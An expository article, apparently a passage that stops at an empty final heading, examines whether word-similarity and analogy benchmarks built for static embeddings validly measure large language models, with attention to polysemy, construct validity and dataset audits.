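# Can tests built for static word embeddings measure large language models? Polysemy and the validity of benchmark scores

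## Word vectors, the tests built for them, and words with several senses

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. Programs learn these vectors from large bodies of text, and words with similar meanings tend to end up with similar vectors. Researchers test the vectors by comparing them with human judgements. Word-similarity datasets contain pairs of words and people's ratings of how close the two meanings are. Word-analogy datasets contain puzzles such as "man is to king as woman is to what?". Bakarov (2018), in *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods*, counts word-pair rating among the most popular evaluation methods, puts analogies second, and traces the ratings back to 1965.

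The best-known of these datasets appeared between 1965 and 2016, and the models researchers first tested on them mostly gave each word a single fixed vector. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind today's chatbots, represent a word differently depending on the text around it. Researchers still test LLMs on the old datasets and compare their scores with those of earlier models. It is unclear what this comparison measures, especially for words with several senses.

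### One vector per word

Word vectors are based on an old observation in linguistics that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. The simplest way to use this observation is to count how often each word in a corpus (a large collection of text) occurs near every other word. Each word then has a row of counts, which can have hundreds of thousands of entries, most of them zero.

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two procedures, later known as word2vec, that learn word vectors by prediction instead of counting. Continuous bag-of-words averages the vectors of the neighbouring words (four before and four after worked best) and predicts the word in the middle. Skip-gram uses the current word to predict its neighbours, up to ten positions away on either side, with fewer training examples from the distant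 ones. The vectors start out random, and after each prediction the program adjusts them slightly to make the right answer more probable. Over billions of words of news text, this moves the vectors of words with the same neighbours closer together. The result is a vector of a few hundred numbers for each word.

In 2014, Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published GloVe, which returned to using word counts. It first counts how often each pair of words occurs close together in the whole corpus. It then adjusts the vectors until the dot product of two words' vectors (their numbers multiplied position by position, then added up) is close to the logarithm of the pair's count, after a small correction for each word.

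Both methods produce static embeddings: one fixed vector for each word form, whatever sentence the word appears in.

### Words with several senses

The word "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. Linguists call this homonymy because the two meanings are unrelated in present-day English. "Newspaper" can mean a publication, the company that produces it, or a physical copy. Linguists call this polysemy because the meanings are related. Work on embeddings often uses "polysemy" for both cases, which is harmless when the difference doesn't matter.

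Counting a word's senses requires a list of them, called a sense inventory. Computational linguists most often use WordNet, a hand-built database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms and links the sets to one another. WordNet has separate entries for a newspaper as a publication, a firm and a physical object, where a pocket dictionary might have only one. It also separates the bank as an institution from the building it occupies, which many speakers would hardly notice as two meanings. Sense granularity is how finely an inventory divides meanings. No fact about English determines the right granularity, so the number of senses a word has depends on the inventory used.

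A static embedding represents all of a word's senses with one vector. *From Word Types to Tokens and Back* (Apidianaki, 2023) explains that this also affects nearby words. Because "mouse" is close to "rat" in one sense and to "keyboard" in another, its single vector draws "rat" and "keyboard" towards each other. Apidianaki cites work by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, who found that a word2vec or GloVe vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the individual senses, and that a suitable algorithm can recover approximations of those sense vectors. But an ordinary comparison between two word vectors uses only the sum.

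Several groups tried to fix this by giving each sense its own vector. Some clustered a word's occurrences by context and computed a vector for each cluster, though early versions of this method needed the number of clusters in advance and sometimes used the same number for every word. Others tied the vectors to WordNet entries, so they divided words into senses as finely or as coarsely as WordNet does.

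### One vector per occurrence

A contextual embedding model computes a new vector each time a word occurs, using the word and the text around it. Apidianaki's example is "bug", in "There is a bug in my soup" and "There is a bug in my code". A contextual model can give "bug" a different vector in each sentence, instead of the single vector a static model has for the word.

ELMo, from 2018, computes a vector for each word in a sentence using two networks, one processing the sentence from left to right and the other from right to left. It combines their internal states with a context-free vector built from the word's spelling. BERT, released soon after, splits the text into words and pieces of words ("playing" may become "play" and "ing"), gives each piece a starting vector, and passes all of them through 12 or 24 layers. Each layer recomputes every piece's vector using information from all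 the others. During training, the program hides about 15% of the pieces, and BERT predicts them from the remaining pieces on both sides.

Most LLMs have a similar layered structure but are trained to predict the next piece of text, so the vector at a given position depends only on the text up to that point. The two "bug" sentences are identical up to and including "bug", so such a model computes the same vector for that word in both, and the vectors differ only from "soup" and "code" onwards. A contextual vector therefore does not necessarily represent the sense a human reader would pick. It also depends on the layer it comes from and, if the word is split into several pieces, on how the researcher combines their vectors. Researchers can also skip the vectors and ask an LLM a question in words.

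### From vectors to a score

To compare two vectors, researchers normally use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 2), the dot product is 4 and each length is √5, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. Doubling all the numbers in u doesn't change the cosine, because it depends only on the vectors' directions.

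A similarity test produces one cosine per word pair, to set against one average human rating per pair. The scales differ, so the usual score compares rankings. Spearman correlation, written ρ, is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Four pairs are enough to see it work. The human ratings below come from WordSim-353, one of the datasets described in the next part; the cosines are invented.

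| Word pair | Human rating (0–10) | Human rank | Model's cosine | Model's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coast – shore | 9.10 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| clothes – closet | 8.00 | 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 4 |
| telephone – communication | 7.5 | 3 | 0.45 | 3 | 0 |
| coffee – cup | 6.8 | 4 | 0.55 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8)/(4 × 15) = 0.2, a poor score. If the model had only swapped the last two pairs, ρ would have been 0.8. Cosines of 0.99, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98 would also have given 0.2, because the formula uses only the ranking.

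The model's low cosine for clothes and closet causes nearly all the loss in its score. Whether the low cosine is a mistake depends on what the raters were judging.

### Word-similarity datasets

Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, use cars to explain the distinction between similarity and relatedness. A car is similar to a bike because both have wheels, carry people and are means of transport. A car is related to petrol because the two occur together in life and in text, but they are not at all similar. The two relations overlap considerably. Hill and colleagues measured the similarity of word pairs from a large free-association experiment by distance in WordNet, and found that it correlated with strength of association at ρ = 0.65. But more than a tenth of these associated pairs, including "refrigerator" and "food", had very low similarity.

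| Dataset | Year | Word pairs | Rating scale | What raters judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG-65 | 1965 | 65 | 0–4 | similarity |
| WordSim-353 | 2002 | 353 | 0–10 | mostly relatedness |
| MEN | 2012 | 3,000 | 0–50 | relatedness |
| SimLex-999 | 2014 | 999 | 0–6, rescaled to 0–10 | similarity |

RG-65 is named after Herbert Rubenstein and John Goodenough, who collected ratings of "similarity of meaning" for 65 pairs of nouns. Hill and colleagues report 15 raters, but Apidianaki reports 51. The words in the low-rated pairs are unrelated as well as dissimilar, so a model that captured only relatedness could still score well.

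WordSim-353 combines two sets of word pairs, one of 153 pairs scored by 13 raters and one of 200 pairs scored by 16. Although the test's full name refers to similarity, Gabrilovich (2002), in *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection*, describes the task as estimating relatedness. The instructions mixed the two ideas. Raters had to score similarity, but the top of the scale stood for very closely related words, and they had to treat opposites as similar.

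Elia Bruni and colleagues built MEN from comparisons instead of absolute ratings. Crowd workers saw two word pairs at a time and picked the one whose words were more related. Each pair appeared in 50 comparisons, and its score is the number of times workers picked it. The words came from a collection of labelled images, so most of them name concrete things.

Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to measure similarity separately from association. They drew 900 pairs from the free-association data, so that the words in each pair were associated to some degree, and added 99 unassociated pairs. The dataset has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs, and covers both concrete and abstract words. The instructions to raters used synonyms ("cup" and "mug") to explain similarity, and gave "car" and "tyre" as an example of words that are related but not similar. Five hundred people took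 part, and every pair had at least 36 raters after unreliable ones were removed. A comparison by Cambridge's Computer Laboratory shows that coast and shore have nearly the same rating in SimLex-999 and the older WordSim-353 (9.00 and 9.10), while clothes and closet fall from 8.00 in WordSim-353 to 1.96 in SimLex-999. The low cosine that hurt the model's score in the worked example would therefore improve its score on SimLex-999.

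People do not agree perfectly on such ratings either. The average correlation between two individual raters is 0.67 for SimLex-999 and 0.61 for WordSim-353.

All four datasets present words without a surrounding sentence. Hill and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that deciding which senses a word has, and which sentences represent them, would have required a good deal of subjective judgement, and that rating every word in every sense would have multiplied the work. They also expected few truly ambiguous words, and thought that the other word in the pair would usually make the sense clear. As a precaution, they kept only words that belong to one part of speech in at least 75% of their uses. This helps with words that are both noun and verb, but not with words like "bank", whose senses of lender and riverside are both nouns.

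### Word-analogy datasets

An analogy question gives three words, a, b and c, and asks for the word d that is to c as b is to a. Write f(w) for the vector of word w. Mikolov and colleagues answered such questions by arithmetic, on the assumption that

f(b) − f(a) + f(c) ≈ f(d)

Suppose, with invented two-number vectors, that "man" is (3, 1), "king" is (3, 4) and "woman" is (1, 1). Then king − man + woman gives (1, 4). The program searches the vocabulary, excluding the three words in the question, for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to that result. The answer is correct if that word is "queen".

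The Google analogy set, which Mikolov and colleagues released with word2vec, has 8,869 semantic questions (capitals and countries, currencies, male and female terms) and 10,675 syntactic ones (plurals, past tenses, comparatives). They listed word pairs by hand and then combined the pairs into questions. For example, they made about 2,500 questions from a list of 68 American cities and their states. Only an exact match counts, so a synonym of the listed answer is marked wrong. In a comparison of models trained on the same text, skip-gram got 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the syntactic ones right.

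In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) considered the Google set too unbalanced because questions about countries and their capitals make up more than half of its semantic part. Their Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) has 99,200 questions on 40 relations, with 50 word pairs for each. It covers ten relations each from inflection, word formation, dictionary relations such as synonymy and part to whole, and general knowledge. BATS accepts more than one correct answer where several exist, such as "mammal" and "canine" for "dog". A GloVe model that scored 80.4% on the Google set scored 28.5% on BATS.

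Gladkova and colleagues also tried to reduce ambiguity. The Google set has pairs like "walk" and "walks", either of which can be a noun or a verb. For the grammatical half of BATS, they excluded words that WordNet lists under more than one part of speech. They could not do the same for the semantic half, because common words are the ones with many uses. WordNet lists even "dog" and "cat" as verbs, so excluding such words from a list of animals would leave mostly rare ones like "aardvark".

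### Old tests, new models

A static model has one vector for each word, so a researcher can compare the cosine between two words' vectors with the human rating for that pair. An LLM has no single vector for a word. The researcher can feed in each word alone, average the word's vectors over many sentences, or put both words in a prompt and ask for a rating, and these methods can give different results. For example, a human rater who sees the made-up pair "bank" and "shore" thinks of rivers, and an LLM that receives both words in one prompt can interpret "bank" the same way. A vector computed from "bank" alone cannot reflect the influence of "shore", and neither can a static vector, which combines the financial and riverside senses in fixed proportions.

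Apidianaki recounts that when contextual models arrived, researchers set these tests aside for a while in favour of fill-in-the-blank tasks and other probes of what a model has learned. Small changes of wording altered the output of these probes, and the answers were hard to mark, since "red", "tasty" and "fruits" are all acceptable ways to complete "Strawberries are ...". Researchers then returned to similarity and analogy datasets, which were more established. They were now applying them to models whose chief advance was the use of context, although a similarity item supplies at most one other word, an analogy item at most three, and neither supplies a sentence. A higher score for the newer model might mean that it represents word meanings better, or that the researcher found a better way of getting a number out of it.

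## What a score on words without context can show in principle

Psychologists dealt with this kind of problem long before language models existed. An anxiety test produces a number, but nobody can observe a person's anxiety directly to check it. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out an approach that later writers still build on or argue with. They call the hidden attribute (anxiety, intelligence, mathematical ability) a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the attribute its users take it to measure.

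### Construct validity and what threatens it

Construct validity matters when a test has neither an outcome that everyone accepts as the standard nor an agreed pool of items to draw from. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer who uses a block test has such an outcome. He doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, so long as the score predicts something he does care about. A teacher who tests twenty words from a list of two hundred that pupils had to learn to spell has such a pool. Word meaning has neither, because there is no list of true similarities and the human ratings are measurements with faults of their own.

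Cronbach and Meehl propose writing down how the construct should relate to other things, in what they call a nomological network, and then checking those relations. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweaty palms, but claiming that it measures anxiety takes more evidence, such as correlations with friends' ratings of tenseness and with another anxiety scale. It also helps if the scores are unrelated to social class and career aims, because then the test is probably not measuring academic ambition. Watching people take a test can also help show what it measures. If students who do badly in a mathematics test keep misreading the questions, their low scores are not clear evidence of weak mathematics.

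Forty years later, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something unrelated to the construct affects scores. It can make a test too hard, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers fail it, or too easy, as when someone already knows the passage in a reading test. Messick thought every test suffers from both threats to some extent. He also held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test, so a score that is good evidence for a modest claim can be poor evidence for a larger one.

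Word-similarity tests are open to both threats. A dataset that covers one sense of each word underrepresents knowledge of word meaning. As for irrelevant variance, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, point to word frequency. They cite an analysis by Tobias Schnabel and colleagues, who looked at the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each word in a set of embeddings and found that

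average frequency rank of neighbours ≈ 1,000 × (frequency rank of the word)^0.17

By this formula, the neighbours of the 100th most common word have an average rank of about 2,200, and those of the 10,000th most common word about 4,800. Words of similar frequency therefore tend to have a higher cosine than their meanings justify, so part of a model's similarity score depends on how common the words are.

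### How LLM benchmarks fare

Researchers have recently begun to apply these ideas to LLMs. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers examined 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles (78.2%) defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

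The review doesn't support the conclusion *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws from such findings, that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading". An article that fails to justify its benchmark leaves the benchmark's validity unknown but doesn't show that it is invalid. In their worked example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics. They doubt only the use of its results as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

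The review covers new benchmarks published from 2018 onwards, so it leaves out the older word datasets, but its advice on reusing data still applies to them. Bean and colleagues give the example of a competition that bans calculators. The setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so an LLM's score on those problems wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers. Researchers who reuse a dataset inherit choices like this and should report them with the score. One such choice in the similarity datasets is to present words without sentences.

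### Why the score cannot measure use of context

Write M(x) for whatever a researcher obtains from model M on input x, whether a vector or an answer in words. In an out-of-context test the inputs are bare words w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, and the researcher computes the score from the outputs for those words:

score(M) = g(M(w₁), M(w₂), …, M(wₙ))

Here g is the whole scoring procedure, for example taking cosines and correlating them with the human ratings. If another model, M′, gives the same output as M for each of the n words, the two models must get the same score, regardless of how they process sentences.

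Two models can get the same score on words without context even if only one of them can use context. For example, an LLM may give "mouse" different vectors in a sentence about cheese and a sentence about keyboards. If we record the LLM's vector for each word on its own, we can build a table that returns that vector regardless of the sentence. This table is a static embedding and ignores context, but it gets the same score as the LLM on every test that presents words on their own. The score therefore cannot measure use of context.

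Putting both words of a pair into one prompt changes the argument only slightly. The test then measures a model's use of one neighbouring word, but a table with one stored answer per pair would get the same score, even though it could not process sentences.

This shows only that models with equal scores could differ in how they handle sentences, not that real models do. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues on other benchmarks, in which models with identical overall scores had very different profiles of narrower abilities. Still, someone could reply that real LLMs that do well on words without context probably also interpret words well in sentences, which would make the old tests an acceptable substitute.

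Whether a correlation with tests of context use would support the old tests depends partly on one's theory of validity. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity*, require that the attribute exists and that variations in it cause variations in the scores. The old tests fail this standard, because a change in how a model treats sentences doesn't affect the score if its responses to bare words stay the same. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach for LLMs because it doesn't require deciding whether a model really possesses an ability such as reasoning. Under this approach, the correlation would count in the old tests' favour, provided that the scores were also unrelated to abilities that should be separate.

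That second condition is hard to meet. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on reasoning tests often correlated as strongly with rankings on knowledge tests as with rankings on other reasoning tests. One likely reason is that some models are better at nearly everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor behind a large set of public benchmark results appeared to be a stand-in for model size. If larger models do better both on bare words and on words in sentences, the two scores will correlate even though the tests measure different things. The old test would then be like the employer's block test, useful for prediction among models of the same general type. It would not be useful for comparing a static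 embedding with an LLM, because a static embedding cannot use context, however high its score.

A model may get consistent scores on several similarity datasets partly because they test it in the same way, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The datasets share nearly all of their method, including bare word pairs, averaged ratings, cosines and Spearman correlation. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

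A low score is also ambiguous. LLMs learn from running text, where words usually have neighbours, so a word on its own may be unusual input. The model's vector for it could be poor even if the model handles the word well in sentences. In Messick's terms, this is construct-irrelevant difficulty, and it affects LLMs more than static embeddings because a static vector doesn't depend on a surrounding sentence.

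A score could also be too high, because the datasets and their ratings have been public for years and an LLM may have seen them in training. Freiesleben makes the general point that the validity of a test depends partly on who takes it, since a test that measures skill in people can measure memory in a model that has seen the answers. This matters most when the researcher asks the model in words for a rating, because the model could then repeat the published number.

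### The "bank" example in numbers

A toy model with two dimensions shows how a missing sense can go unnoticed. Let the finance sense of "bank" be (1, 0) and the river sense (0, 1), and suppose that "money" also has the vector (1, 0) and "shore" the vector (0, 1). If 90% of the uses of "bank" are financial, mixing the senses in that proportion gives

0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 0.1)

This vector has length √(0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.906, so its cosine is 0.9/0.906 ≈ 0.99 with "money" and 0.1/0.906 ≈ 0.11 with "shore".

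| Senses in the vector for "bank" | Vector | Cosine with "money" | Cosine with "shore" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance only | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 90% finance, 10% river | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 70% finance, 30% river | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Half and half | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

WordSim-353 contains the pair bank–money, with a rating of 8.5 out of 10. If this were the only pair with "bank" in a test, the result would not show that the model in the top row, which has the highest cosine, has no river sense. The model in the bottom row represents both senses equally well, but its lower cosine could drop the pair below others in the ranking and reduce the model's score. Faruqui and colleagues object to similarity datasets because a model can score lower for capturing a sense that the dataset left out.

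Adding the pair bank–shore would expose the missing sense, but it still wouldn't measure use of context. Suppose a contextual model separates the senses perfectly, giving "bank" the vector (1, 0) in every financial sentence and (0, 1) in every sentence about rivers. To get a single vector, a researcher averages over a sample of text in which 90% of the occurrences are financial. The average is (0.9, 0.1), the same as the static vector, so both cosines are also the same and the test can't distinguish the two models.

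The mixing rule in this example simplifies the weighted-sum result mentioned earlier, which comes from Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. Imagine that someone labels every "bank" in a corpus as bank₁ or bank₂ and trains a separate vector for each. Arora and colleagues assume that each short stretch of text has a topic, which is also a vector, and that a word is more likely to appear the closer its own vector is to the topic. They prove that, as the corpus grows, the ordinary vector for "bank" then approaches approximately

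(f₁v₁ + f₂v₂) / (f₁ + f₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the vectors of the two senses and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times they occur.

To test the rule, they made artificial ambiguous words by replacing both words of a random pair with a single invented word throughout Wikipedia. They then trained a vector for each invented word. For GloVe, the average cosine between the trained vector and the predicted one was 0.91 with either ten or a thousand pairs. It fell to 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, when about 90% of the vocabulary consisted of invented words. They tested real ambiguous words less directly, by building a vector for each sense from its WordNet definition and example sentences and measuring how close any combination of these sense vectors could come to the word's ordinary vector. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding method. Two unrelated vectors with 300 numbers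 each would normally have a cosine near zero, so this is good evidence for the idea that a word vector is a sum of senses. Because the test allowed any weights, it doesn't support weighting the senses by frequency.

The toy example is therefore cleaner than real embeddings. It places the two senses at right angles, which may be roughly accurate for the unrelated meanings of "bank" but not for the publication and the company that "newspaper" can refer to. Its precision is also misleading. A cosine of 0.91 is an angle of about 24 degrees, whereas the river sense turns the "bank" vector only about 6 degrees away from pure finance. The errors are spread over 300 dimensions and needn't hide the river sense, but the difference between 0.99 and 1.00 means nothing in practice. Rare senses can also disappear. Arora and colleagues recovered senses from ordinary word vectors best when they allowed at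 most five components per word. With more, some components were too small to distinguish from noise.

These complications don't affect the argument about the test. Whatever the exact weights, a researcher can learn almost nothing about the river sense from a pair that involves only the finance sense.

### What raters may be judging

The human rating, which we have so far treated as a fixed standard, can also depend on how a person interprets two words without context. Someone asked to compare "bank" and "shore" might pick the two closest senses, think of the most common sense of each word, or form an average impression over all the senses. In the toy model, with similarity running from 0 to 1 and the average weighted by frequency, these approaches would produce the following ratings.

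| Word pair | Closest senses | Commonest senses | Average over senses | Cosine of the static vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank – money | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| bank – shore | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The rating of 8.5 for bank–money is compatible with all three habits, so it doesn't show which one the raters followed. Only pairs that involve a less common sense of a word, like bank–shore, can show this.

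Which habit raters follow matters because each favors a different kind of model. If they think of the most common senses, the best possible model has no river sense. If they average the senses, a static vector does well. If they choose the closest senses, the ideal model has access to both senses and uses the other word to select one, as an LLM can when it receives the pair in a single prompt.

Geometry limits how well a static embedding can match closest-sense ratings. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, give the example of "mole", which should be close to both "birthmark" and "counterspy" although those two words are unrelated. They call this impossible with one vector per word. Suppose "mole" has a cosine of 0.9 with each of the other words. Each angle is then about 26 degrees, so "birthmark" and "counterspy" are at most 52 degrees apart and their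 cosine is at least 0.62. If they are at right angles instead, their cosines with "mole" cannot both exceed 0.71.

Spearman correlation reduces the problem somewhat, since cosines of 0.71, 0.71 and 0 still rank the two pairs with "mole" above birthmark–counterspy. The model's score drops only when it ranks other pairs wrongly relative to these, for instance when two moderately similar words with one sense each have a cosine of 0.8 and so rank above the pairs with "mole".

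Raters may also differ in how they judge an ambiguous word. If half of them give bank–shore a 9 and the other half a 1, the average is 5, and a model that matches this average doesn't match any rater's judgement.

### The case for testing words alone

The best defence of these tests is that knowing what words mean outside any particular sentence is a separate ability. People can tell that "coast" and "shore" mean nearly the same thing without seeing them used, and thesaurus makers rely on this knowledge. If the claim is only that a model ranks pairs of words much as people do, the lack of sentences is not a flaw. Adding sentences could make the test worse, because a model might then fail by misreading them. Messick notes that whether a skill is irrelevant depends on the construct being measured. For example, skill in explaining mathematics can be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge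 but part of a broader mathematical ability.

Faruqui and colleagues want the field to stop relying on these tests, but they grant that the tests are fast, need little computing power and make it quicker to try out new models. A few hundred cosines are enough for a score. The tests can also be used on both static embeddings and LLMs, whereas a test that requires a different answer in each sentence rules out static embeddings.

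This defence is reasonable for a limited claim but weaker for broader ones. Faruqui and colleagues cite two studies that found no strong correlation between word vectors' similarity scores and their usefulness in practical tasks such as classifying texts, parsing sentences and detecting sentiment. Those studies compared vectors that served as input to other programs, so they don't establish whether the same is true of LLMs. They do show that a high similarity score doesn't necessarily predict anything else well. The datasets are also small. The ten that Faruqui and colleagues list average 781 pairs. They report that Pushpendre Rastogi and colleagues checked improvements that earlier papers had announced on the smaller datasets and found that the differences were not statistically significant.

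Even the limited claim depends on which senses a dataset includes. Someone who knows the word "bank" knows that rivers have banks, so a test that pairs "bank" with "money" but not with "shore" omits part of the knowledge the defence is based on. Researchers can count how often the older datasets omit senses in this way.

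## What the older datasets contain: senses, ratings and answer keys

WordSim-353's rating of 8.5 for bank–money makes sense only if "bank" means a financial institution. Faruqui and colleagues think many similarity datasets are also built as if each word had one sense. Several researchers have checked this by counting the senses of the datasets' words, examining the answer keys, and running models that should do well or badly on the tests. Such audits can show that a test doesn't reward an ability, such as representing the river sense of "bank", but not whether a particular model has that ability.

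### How many of the words have several senses

In *MSD-1030*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2020) counted the senses of the words in eight existing datasets and a new one of their own. They looked up each word in Roget's 21st Century Thesaurus, which sorts a word's synonyms into categories, and treated each category as a sense.

| Dataset | Words | Words with a single sense |
|---|---|---|
| Rare Words | 2,951 | 70.0% |
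| MTurk-287 | 499 | 67.1% |
| MEN | 751 | 58.3% |
| WordSim-353 | 437 | 55.8% |
| SCWS | 1,713 | 47.4% |
| MSD-1030 | 1,030 | 20.4% |

Rare Words and MTurk-287 are similarity datasets like WordSim-353. In SCWS, raters see each word in a passage of text. The other three datasets in the audit consist of multiple-choice synonym questions, and 50% to 82% of their words have a single sense.

These percentages depend on the thesaurus. Yang and Yin (2022), in *Evaluation of Taxonomic and Neural Embedding Methods for Calculating Semantic Similarity*, counted senses with WordNet and found that both words had at most two senses in only 91 of the 666 noun pairs in SimLex-999. That is a different dataset, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but far fewer words in the table would probably count as having one sense under an inventory as fine as WordNet. The figure for MSD-1030 is also uncertain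 because Yen and colleagues give the dataset's number of words as 1,030, which is also its number of word pairs. That may be a coincidence, or they may have counted this dataset differently from the rest.

A pair is ambiguous if either of its words is. In WordSim-353, 55.8% of the words have a single sense, so if the words were paired at random, the proportion of pairs with at least one ambiguous word would be 1 − 0.558² ≈ 0.69. Whether a model needs the less common senses of these words to score well matters more than how many ambiguous words there are.

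### Scores when a model ignores all senses but one

Yen and colleagues tested this with two models, GenSense and SenseRetro, that give a word a separate vector for each sense in Roget. Both start from GloVe vectors and move each sense's vector towards those of its synonyms. In GenSense, the finance sense of "bank" moves towards "stock" and "treasury", and the river sense towards "coast" and "reef".

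A word with several vectors has several cosines with any other word, so the researcher needs a rule for reducing them to one number. Yen and colleagues used MaxSim, a rule from Reisinger and Mooney (2010), in *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning*, which takes the closest pair of senses:

MaxSim(w, w′) = max cos(vᵢ, v′ⱼ), over all i and j

Here v₁, v₂, … are the sense vectors of w, and v′₁, v′₂, … are those of w′. In GenSense, the finance vector of "bank" has a cosine of 0.718 with "money" and 0.547 with "shore". The river vector has a cosine of 0.553 with "money" and 0.764 with "shore". MaxSim is therefore 0.718 for bank–money and 0.764 for bank–shore. If the model had only the finance vector, the bank–shore score would fall to 0.547.

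Discarding every sense except the first one listed in Roget raised the models' scores on all five of the older similarity datasets, although Yen and colleagues had expected it to lower them. They also tried separating the senses more sharply by halving a weight that keeps each sense vector close to the word's original GloVe vector. This moved the finance vector of "bank" closer to "money" (0.750) and the river vector closer to "shore" (0.816), as intended, but lowered the scores.

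| Dataset | GenSense, all senses | First sense only | All senses, separated more sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | 67.6 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| MTurk-287 | 64.1 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| WordSim-353 | 50.5 | 51.9 | 46.7 |
| Rare Words | 33.8 | 35.0 | 32.6 |
| SCWS | 54.8 | 57.6 | 54.7 |

The scores are Spearman correlations multiplied by 100. Without its extra senses, SenseRetro also scored higher on all five datasets, by 1.4 to 4.4 points. On the synonym questions, removing the extra senses mostly lowered scores. GenSense, for example, fell from 64.6% to 52.1% correct on a set of 50 questions for learners of English.

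Yen and colleagues conclude that the similarity datasets favour the dominant sense of each word. Gladkova and Drozd (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluations of Word Embeddings*, describe how this can happen with static vectors. Whether "apple" is closer to "pear" or to "computer" depends on which sense is more common in the training text, so a model's score depends partly on whether the test pairs use the senses that are most common in that text. A preference for either word does not show how good the vectors are.

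The results have other possible explanations, however. MaxSim takes the highest similarity among all pairs of senses, so adding senses can raise it but never lower it. Each extra sense gives two unrelated words another chance to match by accident, so part of the loss may come from MaxSim and badly placed sense vectors. Sharper separation also makes the vectors depend more on a thesaurus and less on which words occur together in text. That alone could lower a model's scores on MEN and WordSim-353, which mostly measure relatedness. On SCWS, where the surrounding text indicates the sense, sharper separation made almost no difference.

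### Small differences and repeated use

Many of the differences in these experiments are only one or two points. Faruqui and colleagues complain that papers on word vectors consistently omit significance tests. They describe a remedy by Rastogi and colleagues, who calculated a minimum difference for each common dataset. A gap below this minimum between two models' correlations with the human ratings isn't significant, unless the models rank the pairs very similarly. Models with similar rankings share most of their errors, so even a small gap between them can be real. Yen and colleagues give no significance tests, but their full and first-sense models share many vectors, and all ten differences on the similarity datasets are in the same direction.

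The similarity datasets also have no standard split between data for tuning a model and data for testing it. A researcher who tries several settings and keeps the one with the best score on WordSim-353 has fitted the model to the test. Splitting the data afterwards doesn't help much, since the parts would be very small and researchers would split it in different ways. Some researchers tune their vectors on one dataset and test them on the others. This reveals settings that suit only one list of words, but if all the datasets favour dominant senses, the tuned vectors will have the same bias and still score well.

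Faruqui and colleagues therefore recommend choosing word vectors by their results in the task they are meant for. The same vectors can rank differently on different tasks, and the researchers don't see this as a fault because different models capture different information. Even a test that predicts usefulness in one setting may not do so in another. Gladkova and Drozd cite results for QVec, a test that matches the dimensions of word vectors to broad categories of meaning from WordNet. The correlation between QVec scores and performance in sentiment detection was 0.32 for vectors with 50 dimensions, 0.78 for 300 and 0.60 for 1,000.

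Yen and colleagues point out that models with several vectors per word are harder to test in a practical task. A program that uses such vectors must first choose a sense for each word, so poor results could come from that choice instead of the vectors. This was one of their reasons for building a better similarity dataset.

### A dataset built from words with several senses

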